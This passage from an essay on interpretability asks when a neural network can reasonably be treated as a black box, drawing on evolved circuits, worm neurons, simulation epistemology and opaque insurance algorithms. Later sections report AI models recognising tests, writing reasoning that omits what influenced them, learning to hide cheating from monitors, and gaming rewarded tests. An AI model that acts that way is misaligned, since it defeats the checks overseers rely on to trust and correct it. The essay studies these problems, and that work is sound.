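Simon also explained why evolution might produce systems with separate parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often interrupt their work, and any unfinished assembly then falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and joins those into larger groups. If each added part brings a 1% chance of interruption, Hora completes a group of ten about nine times out of ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but Tempus completes a watch only about once in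 23,000 tries (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Evolution may likewise produce complex systems more easily when it can build on smaller structures that already work.

### Gene circuits and worms

Pavone and Plebe write in *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain* (2021) that natural selection can produce cognitive systems that work but stay opaque. Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* (2006) shows that evolution also produces parts that people can understand. It describes a few simple arrangements that recur in how genes switch one another on and off in living cells.

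One map of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* has about 420 groups of genes and 520 links between them. About 40 of the groups regulate themselves. If the links were random, each would have about a 1 in 420 chance of returning to the group it came from, so we would expect only one or two groups to regulate themselves.

Another common arrangement is the feed-forward loop. In one version, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Suppose Y takes 20 minutes to build up. If a signal activates X for five minutes, Z never comes on. If the signal lasts an hour, Z comes on after 20 minutes and goes off as soon as the signal stops. The loop therefore doesn't respond to brief signals, which could keep a bacterium from wasting energy preparing to digest a sugar that is about to disappear.

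Nobody designed this loop, yet three arrows and a delay are enough to explain it. Thompson's circuit also responded to how long a signal lasted, but people couldn't explain it so simply. Loops and tangled connections are harder to detect, so biologists may have found the circuits that are easy to understand first. These examples therefore don't show that most of a cell is this easy to understand, and the unexplained genes in the minimal cell are a reason to doubt that it is.

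The roundworm *C. elegans* is a harder case. Scientists understand some of its behaviour well. By killing chosen cells with a laser, for instance, they worked out which neurons make the worm back away from a touch on the head. But they still can't explain everything it does, even though an adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986.

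The map records connections between neurons but not all the ways they affect each other. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one by one in the worm's head and recorded how others responded. The responses differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to. Thompson's unconnected cells posed a similar problem, since even a complete wiring diagram omits influences that don't travel along the wires.

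### Origin, records, size or structure

The table sets out these cases by the two questions, together with size and whether people can study the parts separately.

| System | Size | Did someone specify the parts? | Can people observe the parts? | Can people study the parts separately? | How well do experts understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 3,510 transistors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very well |
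| Thompson's circuit | 32 working cells | No | Partly | Hardly | Poorly |
| Large climate model | Millions of lines | Yes | Yes | Less and less | Partly |
| Minimal cell | 473 genes | People chose them but didn't invent them | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Planetary orbits | Eight planets | No | Yes | Yes | Very well |
| Feed-forward loop | Three genes | No | Yes, with effort | Mostly | Well |
| *C. elegans* | 302 neurons | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

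Whether people made a system is a poor predictor of how hard it is to understand. The planets' orbits are easier to understand than a climate model, even though people specified every line of the model and nobody specified the orbits. This is a problem for any version of the design-history argument that attributes a system's opacity to a lack of design.

Size is not a much better guide than origin to how hard a system is to understand. The microprocessor has about 100 times as many transistors as Thompson's circuit has working cells, and engineers now design chips with tens of billions of transistors. Size does matter when parts interact freely, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950.

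Records of how a system was built help people understand it, but they aren't essential. Engineers can name each module of the microprocessor partly because its designers did, and Jonas and Kording's analyses couldn't recover those modules without that knowledge. But astronomers found Neptune without any such records. Even complete records can fail to explain a system, as with a climate model's code, because a list of patches doesn't show how they affect one another.

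The explanation that best fits these cases is that a system is easier to understand when people can study its parts separately. That isn't enough, since the microprocessor's parts were just as separate when the methods of neuroscience failed to find them. People also need to know what each part does, and biologists often don't know this for the minimal cell. But when the parts all influence one another, people may not be able to say what any single part does.

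Researchers can test whether a system has separate parts before they understand those parts, by changing one and measuring how far the effects spread. Thompson did this by fixing cells at constant values, and Randi and colleagues by activating neurons. Such tests answer a critic who could call this conclusion circular because people may call a system modular only once they understand it. Simon raised a similar concern when he suspected that complex systems without such a structure might largely escape our notice and understanding.

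Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in many ways. A simulation that Nadav Kashtan and Alon published in 2005 is a cleaner comparison because every circuit in it evolved. One goal was to report whether exactly one switch was on in each of two pairs. When the goal never changed, evolution usually produced circuits without clear parts. When the goal alternated every 20 generations between this and reporting whether exactly one switch was on in at least one pair, evolution produced circuits with one part for each pair and another that combined the results.

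These were small simulated circuits, but nobody designed either kind, and they differed only in their history of goals. As with sparse networks, the history mattered because it changed the structure. Selection can create separate parts when goals keep changing, and years of patching can remove them from a program that people wrote.

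## When it is reasonable to treat a network as a black box

People who can't study a system's parts separately can still study what the whole system does. An engineer could have used Thompson's evolved circuit to sort tones without knowing how it worked, as long as she left it on the same patch of chip and kept the room at the right temperature. Whether using it would be wise is a separate question from whether anyone understands it.

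Treating a network as a black box means deciding to ignore how it works, which is different from claiming that people don't know how it works. People often make the same decision about things they understand well. A programmer who needs an alphabetical list calls a standard sorting routine and ignores the code inside it, though she could read it in ten minutes. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, credit the philosopher Helen Meskhidze with a distinction of this kind, in which "black boxing" means deliberately ignoring details of a model that scientists think don't matter for their purpose. The decision needs its own justification, because the fact that nobody understands a network is not a reason to stop asking how it works.

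### Trust without following the steps

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without checking every step that led to them. On Humphreys's idea of essential opacity, nobody can check every step of a large computation, so requiring such a check would seem to rule out believing the results of most computational science. Durán and Formanek instead adapt a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

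Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. The drinker doesn't have to know anything about pumps or water pressure.

Goldman also doesn't require the drinker to know that the machine is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek are stricter, because scientists have to defend their methods. They list four sources of reasons to think a simulation is reliable. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can also check whether differently built models agree, look at how similar programs have done in the past, or ask experts, whose judgement Durán and Formanek consider a weak source on its own. Each source must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods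 become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households, and a faulty random-number generator would spoil its results. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies the view to algorithms in general and calls it externalist because the justification comes from outside the algorithm's workings. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that a system's reliability gives people reasons to use its outputs in deciding what to do, but these reasons are defeasible, which means further evidence can overturn them. A doctor who gets a warning of infection from a reliable network still has to weigh the side effects of antibiotics.

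This standard is the same for makers as for everyone else. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, relying on the same kind of evidence that a hospital might have for a network. But verification is less useful for a trained network than for a simulation. People who build a simulation write down equations, so others can check the program against them. Engineers can check that a network's software multiplies correctly, but nobody wrote down the algorithm that the network was supposed to learn. Evaluating a network therefore depends more on testing its outputs.

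### Asteroids and black holes

A search for asteroids shows how this can work. Sandor Kruk and colleagues asked volunteers to look for the trails that asteroids leave in Hubble Space Telescope images. In a year, 11,482 people found 1,488 trails. The researchers trained a network on the volunteers' classifications and ran it on the full archive, where it picked out 2,487 possible new trails. They checked these themselves and confirmed 1,701.

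Doboszewski and Elder argue that the network's opacity doesn't undermine its reliability here, because people could check the training data, the trained network's performance and its final results by other means. The last check mattered a lot, since the scientists confirmed only 68% of the network's candidates. The reliable process was therefore the network and the scientists together. The scientists checked only those candidates, so their check couldn't show how many trails the network had missed.

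Astronomers who photograph black holes have fewer ways to check their results. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they are so few and far apart that many different images fit the same data. Imaging programs fill the gaps by assuming, for instance, that the image is fairly smooth. To limit bias from these assumptions, the astronomers compare several programs and trust only the features on which the results agree. For Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the results strongly favour a ring but differ on where it is brightest, so the astronomers don't trust the bright spots.

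Neural networks could speed up this work, which has fallen far behind the observations. The 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used data from 2017, and the next image, published in 2024, used data from 2018. The telescope currently observes for about a week a year, and its planned successor would observe for about three months.

Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for using an opaque method. Its training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any bias their choices might introduce. They should also test the method in a domain that people have explored by other means. If they want to use it beyond that domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods. A network that met these conditions could monitor familiar black holes for changes, and Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to require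 that it be interpretable.

PRIMO, a more transparent method, meets these conditions less well. It fills gaps in the data with common patterns learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, without using a deep network. The resulting image of the M87 black hole is about twice as sharp as the original. But the simulations relied partly on a mass estimate from the same 2017 observations, so PRIMO's agreement with the earlier image isn't fully independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder advise against drawing conclusions from the extra detail.

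Doboszewski and Elder worry most about opacity in simulations that people wrote from known physics. Astronomers compared simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A\* with eleven observed facts, and no simulation matched them all. Six seemed to, but each failed at least one test when the researchers ran it for longer. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be wrong, or the program may have introduced numerical errors, and nobody can tell which. In this case, Doboszewski and Elder do want scientists to look inside the simulations. A record of reliability can justify using a system, but it gives little help to someone who has to repair a faulty one.

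### The range of inputs

A record of reliability also covers only the kinds of input that people have tried. Doboszewski and Elder describe a study in which Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained a model on simulated galaxies. The model could use a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in the whole simulated universe to within about 10%. But whichever of two families of simulations they trained it on, it couldn't do this for galaxies from the other. Real galaxies might differ from both families, and because the model was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily tell what it had learned from one family that didn't apply to the other.

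The same thing can happen without a dramatic change in the inputs. Suppose a network misreads one in 1,000 clear medical scans and one in five blurred ones. If 1% of the test scans are blurred, its error rate in testing is about 0.3%. At a clinic with an older scanner, where half the scans are blurred, its error rate would be about 10%. Computational reliabilists can correctly reply that the network was never reliable for blurred scans. But someone has to know that blurring matters before they can test for it, and looking inside the network is one way to find out.

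### Watching machines as ethologists watch animals

Testing a network against known answers is only one way to study it from outside. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a science that studies intelligent machines "as a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". The paper compares this science to ethology, the study of how animals behave in their surroundings, and takes up Herbert Simon's suggestion that there could be a science of artificial things.

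Treating a system as a black box can be useful even when every program involved is simple. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking enormous prices for a textbook about flies. He tracked the prices daily and worked out that one seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other was setting its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book was eventually listed for more than $23 million. The problem came from the interaction between the two rules, so a person who read only one of them would not have seen it.

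The comparison with ethology doesn't support ignoring what is inside a machine, though. Rahwan and colleagues point out that people who study animal behaviour also draw on physiology and biochemistry. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in an individual, what it is for and how it evolved. OpenEvo's *Machine Behavior & Agency*, a page of teaching material from a Max Planck institute, suggests asking his questions about machines too. For a trained network, his questions about mechanism and development are close to the questions about inference opacity and training opacity.

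Ethologists also hide from the animals they watch, because an animal may behave differently when it notices a person. Language models may likewise behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models records of conversations and tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

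Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of tests and follows its instructions in all of those. Testers will see it break them in only 0.5% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 0.5% more precisely but bring testers no closer to the 5%. Needham and colleagues showed that models can often recognise tests, but not that they behave better when they do. A tester who sees only outputs may have no way to rule that out. This wasn't a concern with the asteroid network, because it only sorted images and there was no reason to expect it to sort test images differently.

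### Are people any less opaque?

Some philosophers, including John Zerilli, argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and judges can't fully inspect their own minds, but people accept their decisions if they give sensible reasons.

Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their choices can be unreliable. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

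Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, defends the use of opaque AI in science on the grounds that people don't fully understand their own minds either. He is replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists have to trust people who can take responsibility for their tools, and that nobody can take full responsibility for a tool whose workings nobody understands. Peters thinks this asks too much. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, though they don't know what goes on in the child's brain. By Koskinen's standard, he says, researchers couldn't even take responsibility for their own conclusions. Scientists handle opaque minds with outside checks, such as replication and reporting guidelines, and Peters thinks developers and independent auditors can impose similar checks on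 AI.

This is a good argument against rejecting a system merely because it is opaque. It doesn't show that a network deserves as much trust as a person, and Peters doesn't think human and machine decisions are equally opaque. He notes that people can adjust their later behaviour to match the explanations they have given, which current programs for explaining networks can't do.

Suppose a loan officer says she rejected an applicant because of two missed payments. She may be wrong about her own motives, but if she approves a similar applicant the next day, her colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she has to start treating missed payments as she said she did. When a separate program explains a network's decision, the explanation doesn't change the network. If the program attributes the rejection to missed payments but the network relied on the applicant's address, the explanation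 will be just as wrong next year unless a developer notices and intervenes.

Johansson's group found some evidence that giving a reason can shape later choices. When people chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. An explanation that was false when they gave it had become a better guide to what they would do. This depends on people remembering their reasons, and often on others holding them to those reasons, so an official who never has to explain a decision may be as hard to predict as the network.

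### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text sometimes, but not always, shows how a model reached its answer without anyone having to look inside the network. It can because the model takes in what it has already written when it produces each new token. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. If someone changes the 68 to 78 and the model then answers 418, the written steps were part of the calculation.

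But the model also does a great deal of computation to produce each token, and most of it leaves no trace in the text. If developers reward only correct answers, training favours text that helps the model reach them, whether or not the text mentions everything that influenced the model. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one was a similar failure.

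Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by training on it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it, which made the cheating harder to detect from the text.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals may also change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing, such as whether it is breaking a rule. A bank or hospital that relied on an older model's written reasoning would therefore need to check the new model's reasoning after an upgrade. Ideally, it would change the inputs or the reasoning and see whether the answers change as the text suggests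 they should.

### Black boxes by choice

Sometimes outsiders have to treat a system as a black box only because its owner won't let them see more. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone gives the example of nH Predict, a program that predicted how long elderly American patients would need care after leaving hospital. The insurer UnitedHealth used it in deciding how long to pay. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions, and a US Senate investigation found that the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it introduced the program.

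According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. That would mean fewer than 20 appeals for every 10,000 refusals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so we can't conclude that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. Still, these numbers gave the company a good reason to check a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

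Nobody needed to know how the program worked to see this. The company had the figures, but for years it resisted disclosing how nH Predict worked, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal documents. Cofone recommends disclosure in stages. The public could see how many people a system refuses and how often it makes mistakes, while auditors bound by confidentiality could examine the code. Companies often object that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone answers that people can game only criteria they can easily change without becoming better candidates. Someone who pays her bills on time for years to raise her credit score, for example, is a safer borrower.

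Cofone goes too far when he concludes that opacity "isn't a fact about technology", since he also accepts that engineers often can't say why a deep network gave a certain output. Publishing a system's error rates wouldn't explain its outputs, but it would let outsiders judge its reliability. They can't use computational reliabilism to justify trusting a program whose record is secret. As Kroll argued, outsiders can also ask the people who deploy a system why they thought it fit for its purpose, even if no one knows much about its weights.

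### When outputs are enough

A network that reads postcodes on envelopes can reasonably be treated as a black box. People's handwriting changes slowly, so next year's envelopes will look much like the ones in the tests. If the network misreads a code, a postal worker in the wrong town can see the mistake from the rest of the address, and the letter arrives late. The network can't recognise a test, and its training, which rewards only reading digits, gives it no reason to behave differently during one. Few people would gain much from knowing how it tells a 1 from a 7.

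It may not be reasonable to treat a language model as a black box when it writes and runs software for a company. Its inputs change whenever someone gives it a new kind of task, so a good record on last year's tasks may not carry over. Its mistakes can also be serious, and testing usually can't rule out rare ones. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. It could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million tasks. That may be too many if a failure can delete a customer's records, though it may be acceptable if each failure only wastes a minute.

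Independent checks can make up for many of a network's errors. The network that looked for asteroid trails raised many false alarms, but the method was dependable because scientists confirmed the trails. Checks only help if people carry them out, though, and UnitedHealth's patients rarely appealed. The checks must also be independent of the system's training. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes certain tests, it may learn to score better by recognising those tests and producing the expected answers without solving the problem.

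These conditions are partly matters of degree. A hospital might accept a network whose errors are serious if a doctor reviews every result and the scans come from the same machines as the test scans. It should be much less willing if the doctor usually approves whatever the network suggests. If training has rewarded a system for looking good in tests, more tests of the same kind won't help. People then need evidence from inside the system or from checks on its real work, or they can follow Rudin and use a simpler model when one performs well enough.
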